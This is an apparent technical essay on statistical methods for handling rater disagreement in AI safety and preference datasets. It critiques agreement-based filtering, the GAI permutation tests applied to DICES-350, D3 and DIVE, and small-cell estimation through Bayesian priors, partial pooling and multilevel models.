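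In the worker survey, filtering by any score at any cutoff classified people no more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer raises accuracy and removing a genuine respondent lowers it by the same amount, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff must have been genuine. Results were slightly better for the chatbot ratings, where average agreement and MACE helped only if they removed less than 10% of raters, and worked best at 2% to 4%. As the filters removed more people, the average answer moved away from that of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing less than 5%.

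These filters fail partly because disagreeing with other raters is a poor sign of spamming. Most spammers varied their answers as much as genuine raters did, and the few who stood out mostly repeated the same answer. A filter may keep a rater who always chooses the most popular answer, since that rater will agree with others quite often, and remove one who reads every item but holds an unusual view.

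*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters, so it doesn't treat disagreement between groups as carelessness. In simulations where a minority made up 20% of raters, its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulations shared the model's assumptions, including a single view within each group, so real data would be harder. Smaller groups also need more ratings per item. Five were enough to recover the answers of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but a 10% minority would have needed more than 15.

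Rastogi and colleagues screened raters for DIVE, their dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, without using agreement scores. They inserted harmless images as attention checks, looked for rushed or inconsistent answers, and reviewed suspicious raters by hand. They also flagged people who chose "not harmful" very often, because someone who always gives that answer would pass the attention checks.

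### Why a filtered test set flatters the filter

Developers often justify a filter by showing that a model trained on the filtered data scores well on test data filtered the same way. But nearly any model will score better on such a test than on unfiltered data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders who had labelled texts for earlier studies. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models agreed with a human about 89% of the time when two other humans had agreed on the text, and about 66% of the time when they had not.

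In the example with three raters, a perfect model that always gives the majority view of the whole population would match one randomly chosen rater 69% of the time. On items where all three raters agree, it would match their label 89% of the time. Filtering therefore adds 20 points to the model's score, although the model itself is unchanged.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports an experiment that separates the effect of filtering the training data from the effect of filtering the test data. Three people judged which of two chatbot responses was more engaging, and Meta trained reward models on different subsets of their labels. The pointwise model scores each response separately, while the pairwise model takes both as input. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

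| Training labels | Pointwise, one random label per test pair | Pointwise, unanimous test pairs | Pairwise, one random label per test pair | Pairwise, unanimous test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| One random label per pair | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |
| All three labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |

Filtering the test data raises every score by 8 to 12 points, even for models not trained on these labels. Filtering the training data makes almost no difference. The pairwise model scores 60.7% with no filter and 72.9% when both the training and test data are filtered. The model trained on one random label per pair gains nearly all of these 12 points when only the test data is filtered. A developer who compared only the unfiltered and fully filtered versions could wrongly attribute the gain to filtering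 the training data.

*CharacterFlywheel* concludes that single labels are too noisy to measure improvement and that developers should test on unanimous pairs. This has some merit, since in the example with three raters, a model that picked the majority view ten percentage points more often would score about four points higher on single labels and eight points higher on unanimous items. But a test on unanimous pairs doesn't measure performance on divided pairs. Training on unanimous pairs raised the pointwise model's score by four points on such pairs and left its score on random labels unchanged. If both tests drew on the same pool of pairs, either the model got worse on divided pairs or the difference is due to chance.

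Filtering the training data can still be useful. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to detect offensive tweets, using sets of 900 tweets grouped by how many of five raters agreed. Training on unanimous tweets gave a score of 0.746, compared with 0.734 for tweets with a 4–1 split and 0.639 for those with a 3–2 split. Adding the 3–2 tweets to the other two sets lowered the score slightly, from 0.755 to 0.745. They also cite an earlier study in which removing items with low agreement improved classifiers on four of five tasks.

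A classifier therefore seems to learn less from divided items, which is a good reason to spend less on them. But the developer must pay for several labels per item to find out which items to discard. In Meta's experiment, one random label per pair worked about as well as three labels and a filter. The unanimous set contained fewer pairs, so each was probably worth more for training, but the money spent on three labels per pair would have bought single labels for three times as many pairs.

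For a fair comparison, a developer would train one model on filtered labels and another on the same number of unfiltered labels. The developer would then test both on the same items, not selected for agreement, using every answer from raters who had no part in the filtering. The score should compare each model's predicted distribution of answers with the real one, because accuracy rewards a model for always giving the most popular answer.

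Ivey and colleagues came close to this design. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered labels, then tested them against the full range of answers from a separate set of raters. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's cleaned labels matched the real distributions better than models trained on raw labels, and even a simple majority vote helped. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant. Removing noise can help a model predict disagreement, though not on every task.

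### Choosing the most divided items

Researchers who study disagreement sometimes select for it instead. Rastogi and colleagues took DIVE's 1,000 items from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of 5,219 prompts and images that people had submitted as unsafe. Each item already had six annotations, one from the submitter, who always said "unsafe", and five from raters trained in safety policy. Within each combination of harm type and topic, Rastogi and colleagues first took the items with three "unsafe" votes, then those with two, four, one, five and six, until they had enough, usually 50.

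| "Unsafe" votes out of six | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items in Adversarial Nibbler | 1,768 | 447 | 219 | 196 | 281 | 2,308 |
| Items in DIVE | 366 | 228 | 165 | 134 | 52 | 55 |

Items with two to four "unsafe" votes make up 17% of the original collection but 53% of DIVE, while items that everyone considered unsafe fall from 44% to under 6%. This selection suits a study of how groups differ, because unanimous items show little about those differences. But DIVE overstates how contested such images usually are, just as a dataset of unanimous items would understate it.

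Regression to the mean also occurs when items are selected for disagreement. If six raters split three to three, 40% of the possible pairs agree. If opinion across items follows a Beta(2,2) distribution, two new raters would agree on such an item 55% of the time, closer to the 60% average across all items. DIVE's published ratings come from new raters, so they don't have this bias, but using new raters doesn't change which items are in the dataset.

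An analyst could partly correct for the selection by weighting DIVE's items to match the original collection. Each of the 55 items with six "unsafe" votes would get a weight of about eight, and each item with three such votes would get a weight of about a quarter. The result would depend heavily on those 55 items and would still describe only images someone had submitted as unsafe, rather than the images people ordinarily generate.

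### When filtering is defensible

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, there is one correct answer, so any other answer is a mistake. If they identify sexist or political language, they must draw on their own beliefs and experience, so disagreement is part of what the researcher should measure. Many tasks, such as labelling an ambiguous image, fall in between. Filtering by agreement is easiest to justify for the counting task and hardest for questions about values.

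Even for tasks with a correct answer, unanimity is only a rough guide to it. In a dataset described in *AdaptEvo* (2026), four people labelled each of 3,395 cases, and a language model checked whether the evidence supported the reference label and its rationale. It rated the support as ambiguous or lacking in 27% of the unanimous cases and 57% of the others. The model can be wrong too, but the gap suggests that unanimous labels are more likely to be correct.

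Stricter rules can also produce misleading agreement, even when no data are filtered out. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers defined television violence in detail so that their raters would agree. The raters did, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

For questions about values, developers can remove careless raters using evidence other than agreement, such as attention checks or repeated questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes excluding people who contradict their own earlier answers, as well as responses to items where rewording changes the answer. Someone with an unusual but settled view would pass the consistency test. But the paper also suggests giving less weight to items on which raters disagree, which would bring back the problem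 with filtering by agreement.

Developers sometimes need clear cases, for instance to train new raters or to check that a model gets the obvious ones right. Filtering by agreement is reasonable for this as long as they don't use the surviving items to estimate how much people agree. To estimate that as well, they can ask new raters to judge a sample of the items that passed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar check on a filter that used reward models instead of people to decide which preference labels to keep. Human judgments matched 86% of the labels kept by the final version, compared with 69% for one of the simpler filters. The judges had not chosen the labels, so the filtering did not guarantee that they would agree with them.

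## Rater studies that planned their subgroups

Some safety researchers decide in advance which groups to compare, recruit raters from each group and keep their disagreements in the data. They can then measure separately how much the members of a group agree with each other and how much they agree with everyone else. Three datasets use this design.

| | DICES-350 | D3 | DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | chatbot conversations | social media comments | AI-generated images |
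| Items | 350 | 4,554 | 1,000 |
| Raters | 104 | 4,309 | 637 |
| Items per rater | 350 | about 35 | about 50 |
| Ratings per item | 104 | about 33 | about 32 |

The number of raters can be misleading, because two people's ratings are comparable only on items they both rated. Every DICES-350 rater rated the same 350 conversations. Two DIVE raters typically have two or three images in common, and most pairs of D3 raters have no comments in common.

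### Agreement inside and outside a group

Prabhakaran and colleagues built GRASP to find groups of raters with a distinctive view of a task. They measure agreement inside a group with Krippendorff's alpha, which they call *inter-rater reliability* (IRR). For agreement with outsiders they use *cross-replication reliability* (XRR), which is similar to alpha but pairs each member of the group with people outside it. The *Group Association Index* (GAI) is the ratio of the two:

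GAI = IRR / XRR.

The GAI is useful because neither IRR nor XRR means much alone. If both are high, the task is probably easy and everyone agrees. If both are low, people disagree whatever group they belong to. In either case the GAI is close to 1, which *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) interprets as little or no group association. A GAI above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. A GAI below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, perhaps because the group contains two camps that its label doesn't distinguish.

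### Why shuffling works for small groups

Nine people can look cohesive by chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues use a *permutation test*. For White men in DICES-350, of whom there are nine, it works like this:

1. Calculate the GAI of the nine White men.
2. Shuffle the demographic profiles among all 104 raters, leaving each rater's answers unchanged. The label "White man" now belongs to nine random people.
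3. Calculate the GAI of those nine people.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the random groups have a more extreme GAI than the real one.

The random groups have the same number of people as the real group, so any inflation from size affects them equally. Small random groups also vary more, so a small real group needs a more extreme result to stand out. The test keeps each person's 350 answers together, so it doesn't treat them as 350 independent pieces of evidence.

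For DICES-350, Prabhakaran and colleagues report alpha and *negentropy*, which is the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy, so higher values mean more agreement. Negentropy is a plug-in estimate, so it is inflated in small groups. The four multiracial women score 0.470 and the 47 men score 0.419, but random groups of four usually score above 0.470. Compared with random groups of the same size, the women agree less and the men agree slightly more. The women's difference is significant before correction for multiple testing.

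The published formula for the p-value counts only random groups on the same side of the median as the real group, so a threshold of 0.05 selects both the top 5% and the bottom 5%. If demographic labels made no difference, about 10% of groups would still count as significant. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to these p-values would likewise set the target false discovery rate at 10% instead of 5%.

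The formula also counts only random groups that exceed the observed value, not those that tie with it. Suppose an analyst applied it to a group of one, measuring agreement as the share of the most popular answer. That share is 100% in the real group and in every random group of one. No random group exceeds the real value, so the p-value would be zero, the strongest possible evidence of unusual agreement. Counting ties would give the correct p-value of 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested no group smaller than four, so this flaw probably had little effect on their results, but anyone applying the formula to smaller groups would need to count ties.

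### DICES-350

In DICES-350, 123 people judged conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. They rated each conversation for 16 kinds of harm, and Prabhakaran and colleagues count it as unsafe if a rater found any of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out 19 raters whom the dataset's creators considered unreliable.

The recruitment plan called for roughly equal numbers in 12 combinations of race and age. The final pool is much less even, with 18 White raters in the oldest age group and only two White Millennials. It also includes 13 multiracial raters, who were not part of the 12 combinations. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore tested ten combinations of race and gender, which have four to 16 people each. Five of them had a significant GAI before correction, although chance alone would produce about one.

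| Group | Raters | IRR | XRR | GAI | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | after correction |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | before correction only |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | before correction only |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | before correction only |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | before correction only |
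| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.312 | no |

The four multiracial women have the most extreme GAI of any group, but the test rightly finds it not significant, because four raters chosen at random often produce a value that far from 1.

White men are the only group whose GAI remained significant after correction, and they also stand out on negentropy and the share of the most popular answer, but they were far from a consensus. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, so two of them would agree about 62% of the time by chance. Their alpha of 0.218 implies that they agreed about 71% of the time. Two raters from the whole pool, who chose "safe" by about two to one, agreed about 63% of the time. Most of the gap between 71% and 63% comes from White men saying "safe" more often, and only a little from their picking out the same conversations as unsafe.

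Race is also correlated with age in this pool. 72% of the White raters are in the oldest group, while 57% of the Black raters are in the youngest. Age made no significant difference by itself, so it is a less likely explanation, but two White Millennials are too few to separate race from age within this group.

The published figures also allow a direct check on whether smaller groups agree more. The table averages these figures over all 104 raters, weighting each group by its size.

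| Split by | Groups | Average negentropy | Average IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Age | 3 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Race | 5 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Race and gender | 10 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Negentropy rises with every increase in the number of groups, as expected for plug-in estimates, while IRR doesn't change. Every row uses the same answers from the same people. An analyst who looked only at negentropy would conclude that race and gender together reveal hidden agreement. Under the usual approximation, the entropy shortfall would explain 0.04 to 0.08 of the total rise of about 0.10, depending on how often raters answered "unsure". The rest may reflect real differences, such as White men's preference for "safe".

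### A second test of the same raters

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (*Are we chasing ghosts?*, 2026) also compared real groups with random groups of the same size, but they measured polarization, the extent to which a group's ratings form separate peaks. They tested one attribute at a time on all 123 DICES-350 raters, using only the question about unfair bias. After correction for multiple testing, only Black raters (−0.043) and Asian raters (0.066) differed significantly from random groups.

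A positive score means that a group is more divided internally than random groups, because the formula subtracts the random groups' polarization from the real group's. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead interpret a positive score as disagreement with other groups. By the formula, Black raters were slightly less divided than random groups and Asian raters slightly more. GRASP's IRR figures point in the same direction (0.193 for Black raters and 0.145 for Asian raters), but neither is significant. Two reasonable tests of largely the same people thus single out different groups, perhaps partly because they used different questions.

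Another experiment by Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos shows how easily a search finds agreement. For each conversation in DICES-350 and its larger companion, DICES-990, they randomly divided the raters 1,000 times into groups as small as three. Every conversation had at least one random group with no polarization. They conclude that some grouping of the raters can fully account for the disagreement.

A simpler explanation is chance. Three people drawn at random from an evenly split crowd agree a quarter of the time, so among thousands of random groups some are bound to be unanimous. In two other datasets, with only five or six raters per comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos could not always find such a group. They suggest that the relevant kind of person may have been missing from those raters. But five raters also form only 16 possible groups of three or more, so agreement by chance has far fewer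 opportunities to occur.

### D3 and the trouble with ratios

D3 is much larger. Its raters come from 21 countries in eight regions, and they scored comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Prabhakaran and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as offensive. They calculated the GAI of 54 groups, and ten results remained significant after correction. The most dependable are those for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.361), North America (1.307) and Western Europe (1.222), which are whole regions with over 500 raters each.

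The two highest GAI values belong to much smaller groups. Raters over 50 from the Sinosphere (China and countries with strong Chinese cultural influence) have a GAI of 2.225, and the "Other" gender group has 2.172. The paper's text reports both as significant after correction, but its tables show that only the first is. For the "Other" group, neither the IRR nor the XRR is significant even without correction.

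Raters worked in about 130 batches of 35 comments, and only people in the same batch rated the same comments. If the 41 members of the "Other" group were spread across batches at random, only about six pairs of them would share a batch, and the estimate of agreement within the group would rest on those pairs.

The 104 older Sinosphere raters would form perhaps 30 to 40 such pairs. Their XRR of 0.061 is significantly low, which shows that they disagreed with everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues also describe them as highly cohesive, but the group's IRR of 0.137 is not significantly above that of random groups, so it doesn't show that these raters agreed unusually well with each other.

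A ratio with a small denominator is also very sensitive to error. If this group's XRR were 0.041 instead of 0.061, its GAI would be 3.3, and if it were 0.081, the GAI would be 1.7. The index breaks down when XRR is near zero. A group with an IRR of 0.10 has a GAI of 10 if its XRR is 0.01 and −10 if its XRR is −0.01, so a change of only 0.02 moves it from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If IRR is −0.10 and XRR is −0.05, the GAI is 2, which suggests strong cohesion even though the group's members systematically disagree.

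The permutation test still works in such cases, because the ratios of random groups are just as unstable. But GAI values aren't comparable between groups with very different denominators. Analysts can avoid most of the problem by reporting IRR, XRR and the difference between them.

### The highest group on each axis

Prabhakaran and colleagues also define a *diversity sensitivity index* to advise developers on which kinds of diversity matter most when they recruit raters. The index is the highest GAI among the groups on an axis such as age or race. In DICES-350 it is 1.052 for age, 1.071 for gender, 1.139 for race, and 1.262 for race and gender combined. They conclude that diversity of race and gender is crucial for this task and that age may matter less.

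This maximum is inflated, like the top result among 30 survey groups, and the inflation is greater on an axis with more and smaller groups. If every group had a true GAI of 1 and a standard error of 0.1, the higher of two groups would average 1.06 and the highest of ten would average 1.15. The combined axis would therefore tend to have a higher maximum than age even if all the groups had the same true GAI.

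Prabhakaran and colleagues treat the index as significant whenever the top group's own GAI is significant, which ignores the advantage that group gets from being selected as the highest. The maxT method would account for this by comparing the real maximum with the maximums from shuffled data. The comparison with age is also incomplete because they did not test age in combination with race, though they acknowledge that such combinations might reveal other associations.

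### DIVE's thirty groups

DIVE's design solves some of these problems. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and about 21 per group remained after quality checks. Because the groups are nearly equal in size, ethnicity isn't confounded with age as it is in DICES-350, and no group has an unusually high or low GAI just because it is much smaller than others defined by the same attributes.

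The weakness is that each group gave very few ratings to any single image. Rastogi and colleagues divided the 1,000 images among the members of each group, about 50 per person, so that 20 people would cover the whole set once. The 31,980 ratings, spread over 1,000 images and 30 groups, average 1.07 per group per image.

At least 86% of the non-empty cells contain only one person's rating. The average group gave 1,066 ratings to 936 different images, which leaves 130 ratings beyond the first for each image. So at most 130 images had two or more ratings from the group, at least 806 had exactly one, and 64 had none. If a developer looked up what Black GenZ women thought of a particular image, they would usually find one woman's opinion.

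Rastogi and colleagues avoid this mistake in their main analysis by pooling ratings over all the images. Only the GAIs of Black raters overall (1.12), Black Millennials (1.29) and Black GenZ raters (1.38) remained significant after correction.

These three results have different causes. Black raters overall had a significantly low XRR (0.230) but an ordinary IRR (0.257), so they stood out by disagreeing with others. The DIVE paper describes this the wrong way round, as high XRR and low IRR. An earlier report on the same data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), describes it correctly. Black GenZ raters had an ordinary XRR (0.235) and the highest IRR of any group (0.326), so they did agree with each other more than random groups did. Black Millennials were similar, with an IRR of 0.307. Black GenX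 raters had an IRR of 0.241, about the same as the whole pool.

The difference between IRR and XRR is 0.091 for Black GenZ raters and 0.076 for the older Sinosphere raters in D3. The Black GenZ raters have the larger difference but a much lower GAI, because their XRR is almost four times as high.

Each image usually had one rating from a Black GenZ man and one from a Black GenZ woman, so about four out of five comparisons among Black GenZ raters pair a man with a woman. The group's high IRR is therefore evidence that its men and women share a view of harm, and it gives no particular reason to split the group by gender.

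The same design slightly weakens the permutation test. Members of the same three-way group mostly saw different images, so the real Black GenZ group has about 1,400 ratings to compare with each other, while a random group of about 42 raters would have roughly 2,200. If Rastogi and colleagues shuffled profiles freely among all raters, as GRASP prescribes, the random groups varied less than they should have, which makes the p-values somewhat too small. The results for Black GenZ raters and Black Millennials may well remain significant under a stricter test, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

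### Do finer groups agree more?

Rastogi and colleagues write in their introduction that groups defined by all three attributes are more cohesive than groups defined by one. However, neither their paper and its appendix nor the earlier 2024 report gives a GAI or IRR for any three-way group, so no published evidence supports the claim.

The results for one and two attributes don't support a general version of the claim. The table shows IRR for all 41 groups.

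| Groups defined by | Number | Lowest IRR | Average IRR | Highest IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.238 | 0.246 | 0.253 |
| Age | 3 | 0.233 | 0.248 | 0.259 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.233 | 0.252 | 0.268 |
| Gender and age | 6 | 0.235 | 0.248 | 0.261 |
| Gender and ethnicity | 10 | 0.213 | 0.255 | 0.293 |
| Age and ethnicity | 15 | 0.189 | 0.257 | 0.326 |

The average IRR barely changes, from 0.252 for ethnicity to 0.257 for age and ethnicity together, but the range becomes much wider. Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the groups at the top, such as Black GenZ raters. East Asian GenX raters, near the bottom, have an IRR of 0.189 and a GAI of 0.83, and they agree with each other less than East Asian raters or GenX raters do overall. Some of the wider range is noise, because estimates for smaller groups are less precise, but some of it probably reflects real differences in agreement.

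Measuring agreement within the 30 three-way groups would require more overlap in the images their members rated. An average group has only about 130 comparisons between its own members, and most involve the few people recruited beyond the 20 needed to cover the images once. With the same number of ratings, Rastogi and colleagues could have used 500 images and had about two people from every group rate each one. This would have covered fewer images but let them compare the members of each group directly.

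### Differences between groups

Groups can differ reliably on average even when their members disagree a lot. In DIVE, a woman's rating of how harmful she personally found an image was higher than a man's with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. A Black rater's was higher than a White rater's with probability 0.57. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. Each group had more than a hundred people, and single ratings don't bias these comparisons because the average of many single ratings is still a fair estimate of a group's average.

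The gaps narrow to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity when raters judge how harmful *others* would find an image. People therefore seem to know that others may react differently. The GAI analysis uses the higher of each rater's two scores, so it mixes the two kinds of judgment.

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used pooling to compare how closely scores from all 30 three-way groups tracked the severity of harm, as judged either by trained raters or by everyone outside the group. The Black groups tracked severity least closely when the other raters were the standard, but not when trained raters were. Against the trained raters' judgments, higher scores from the Latine and East Asian groups were the least reliable sign of greater harm.

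This supports the earlier finding that Black raters stand out by disagreeing with the rest of the pool. It isn't independent confirmation, because both findings use the same ratings. It also doesn't measure agreement within a group. A group's ratings could match the rest of the pool's poorly because its members share a different view or because they disagree with each other.

Claims about particular images need more caution. Rastogi and colleagues used a simulation to find images that one group would flag as unsafe and everyone else would consider safe. For each image, they drew five ratings from each side 100 times, and they kept the image if the two sides differed in at least half of the draws. The South Asian, Latine and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images involving bias that others considered safe. But an ethnic group has only about six ratings per image, so nearly all of the draws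 reuse the same few people. Repeating the draw can't show whether six other members of the group would have flagged the image too. Shuffling the ethnic labels and recounting the flagged images would show how many to expect by chance.

Even a real difference in verdicts does not necessarily mean that groups have different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares the rules that models learned from the majority votes of each demographic group in DICES. Rules found for only one group were often alternative ways of reaching verdicts that both groups shared. The paper does not claim that demographic identity causes differences in safety judgments.

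Recruitment also limits how well these studies' results generalize to the wider population. DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education, and had opted in to studies with harmful content. Its "East Asian" category includes people who identified as Middle Eastern, and its "South Asian" category includes Southeast Asians. A permutation test can show that a subgroup's raters differ from random members of the same pool, but it can't correct for who joined the pool or for labels that combine several communities.

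## Estimates that allow for sparse cells

A permutation test can show that a group differs from randomly chosen raters, but developers usually want to know what share of the people a cell represents hold a view. The sample share is a poor estimate of this when the cell is small. A better estimate includes a margin of error and uses data from other cells.

### What a unanimous cell can rule out

Suppose all n respondents in a cell support a view. If the true share of supporters is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. The exact two-sided 95% confidence interval excludes every p for which this probability is below 2.5%, so it runs from 0.025^(1/n) to 1.

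| Unanimous respondents | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on true support | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

If a subgroup has only one respondent and that person agrees, 97% of the people in the subgroup could still disagree. The lower bound on the share who agree rises above 0.90 only with at least 36 unanimous respondents. An analyst who cares only about the lower bound can use a tail probability of 0.05 instead of 0.025, which reduces the number needed to 29.

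The confidence interval in most introductory textbooks, the sample share plus or minus 1.96 × √[share × (1 − share)/n], fails when a cell is unanimous. If the share is 1, the square root is zero, so even a single respondent gives an estimate of 100% with no margin of error. Bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the respondents, has the same flaw, because every resample of a unanimous cell is also unanimous.

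Even the exact interval can mislead an analyst who looks only at unanimous cells. Suppose every profile is split 50–50 and every cell has ten people. About one cell in 500 will be unanimous, and its interval will start at 0.69, which excludes the true share of 0.5. The interval contains the true share for at least 95% of all cells, but it fails for every cell that looks like a consensus. The analyst could have learned from the other cells that opinion is divided nearly everywhere, so a good estimate should use them.

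### Adding imaginary respondents

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution over the possible shares. For a yes-or-no question, the prior is usually a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which has the same effect as adding *a* yes votes and *b* no votes to the data. If *k* of *n* respondents say yes, the estimated support is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The Dirichlet distribution does the same for questions with several options, with a separate added count for each option.

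Klugmann and Kondermann use a Dirichlet prior to estimate how ambiguous a labelling task is. They add the prior counts to the observed ones, draw many sets of population shares from the resulting distribution, and calculate the ambiguity of each set, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single number. In one of their examples, ten annotators choose the first of three categories, one chooses the second, and one chooses the third. The plug-in entropy is 52% of its maximum. When one imaginary count is added to each category, the expected entropy rises to 64%, which they find surprisingly high for such a clear majority.

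Their formula also gives the expected value of S, the probability that two people from the population agree. If there is no "can't solve" option, it is

Σ α(α + 1) / [A(A + 1)],

where α is the prior count plus the observed count for each option, and A is the total of all the α. The table applies this to unanimous cells on a question with three options.

| Unanimous respondents | Expected S, 0.5 added per option | Expected S, 1 added per option | Expected S, 2 added per option |
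|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

If the prior treats all options alike, the first respondent's answer is some evidence of which option is more popular, but it provides no information about whether a second person would give the same answer. It leaves the whole distribution of S unchanged, not just the average.

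The columns also differ a lot, especially for small cells. Klugmann and Kondermann warn that no prior is best for every task and add one count per option as a compromise. They find that the Bayesian estimates, unlike the plug-in estimate, can be biased in either direction, depending on the true shares.

### Borrowing from other cells

A prior that treats all options alike uses no information from the rest of the survey. *Partial pooling* estimates each cell from both its own data and the other cells' data, relying more on the other cells when the cell is small. For example, if 60% of all respondents support a view, an analyst could give this figure the weight of 20 people by adding 12 supporters and eight opponents to each cell's data.

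| Respondents, all supporters | Sample share | Pooled estimate | Probability that true support exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 21% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 79% |

All four cells with respondents would pass a filter for unanimity, but only the cell of 30 is probably a consensus.

The weight of 20 reflects an assumption about how much profiles differ. If average support is m and the weight is w, the variance of true support between profiles is m(1 − m)/(w + 1), which here gives a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Dividing the variance by m(1 − m) leaves 1/(w + 1), which is the co-worker index from research on segregation. An analyst can therefore estimate the weight from cells with at least two people.

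With a weight of 20, two people who share a profile agree 54% of the time, compared with 52% for two people drawn from the whole population. If people who share a profile agreed 76% of the time, the weight would be 1. One supporter would then give an estimate of 0.80, and three would give 0.90. Partial pooling doesn't assume that profiles are all alike, and it relies more on small cells when people who share a profile agree more often in the data.

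The weight is uncertain. With 500 pairs, the agreement rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, about as large as the gap between 52% and 54%, so any weight of about 6 or more would be compatible with the data. This hardly matters for a singleton, since its estimate stays between 0.60 and 0.66 over that range.

### Added counts in Polis

Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, uses added counts to find statements that different camps accept. Taiwan's government has used it in deliberations on subjects such as the regulation of Uber. Participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements, and the software sorts them into two to five groups by their voting patterns. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for the chance that a member of a group agrees with a statement:

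(1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes).

With no votes, this equals one half. Polis multiplies the results for all the groups to get a score called *group-aware consensus*.

If one person in each of two groups votes on a statement and both agree, the score is 1 without the added counts and 0.44 with them. The protection is weak, however. Three votes in each group, all agreeing, give a score of 0.64, slightly above the 0.63 for a statement that 80 out of 100 people support in each group. Adding 12 agreeing votes and eight others to each group instead would reverse the order, with scores of 0.43 and 0.59.

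In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise Polis for relying on one division of the participants into groups, which may miss other important splits. They propose splitting people by whether they approve of each statement in turn, and measuring how well the statement being scored does on both sides of each split. Its score is the average over all splits. In their experiments, such scores were significantly more robust to missing votes than those from the Polis approach.

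### Multilevel models

Pulling every profile towards the same 60% wastes information. If older people and Buddhists both support a view more than average, an older Buddhist probably does too. A multilevel model uses this by splitting each profile's support into parts:

log-odds of support = overall level + sex + age + religion + income + profile.

Modelling the log-odds of a share p, ln[p/(1 − p)], keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The terms for single attributes are called *main effects*. Two sexes, six age bands, eight religions and ten income brackets give 26 main effects, compared with 960 profiles, so each is estimated from many more people. An analyst can also add *interactions* for the 236 pairs of attributes, such as young Buddhists.

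Each kind of term has its own variance, which the model estimates from the data. The model pulls all eight religion terms close to zero if the religions differ little, and leaves them close to their raw estimates if the religions differ a lot. The profile term accounts for whatever the sum of the attribute terms doesn't explain.

For example, suppose overall support is 60%, or 0.41 in log-odds. If being over 65 adds 0.3 and being Buddhist adds 0.5, the total is 1.21, or 77% support. If profiles typically differ from such sums by 0.4 and the data include only one older Buddhist, nearly all of the estimate for that profile comes from other people. That one respondent raises the estimate to about 78% by supporting the view, or lowers it to about 75% by opposing it.

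Neural networks can similarly share information between profiles. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks et al., 2025) describes a model that sends each rating task through a few of its specialised subnetworks, chosen partly by the annotator's demographics. In the paper's largest dataset, on toxic comments, 17,172 annotators belong to 2,535 combinations of attributes, or about seven per combination. The model predicted ratings more accurately than every competitor in each demographic group compared. On the DICES-350 safety ratings, where demographics had little influence, a fine-tuned Llama model that read the annotator's demographics as text did better.

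Xu and colleagues also used a language model to generate ratings for sparsely covered groups, and these matched human ratings moderately well. Such ratings may help train a model, but they don't add respondents. If a language model gives similar answers for everyone in a group, adding those answers to a small cell would create false consensus.

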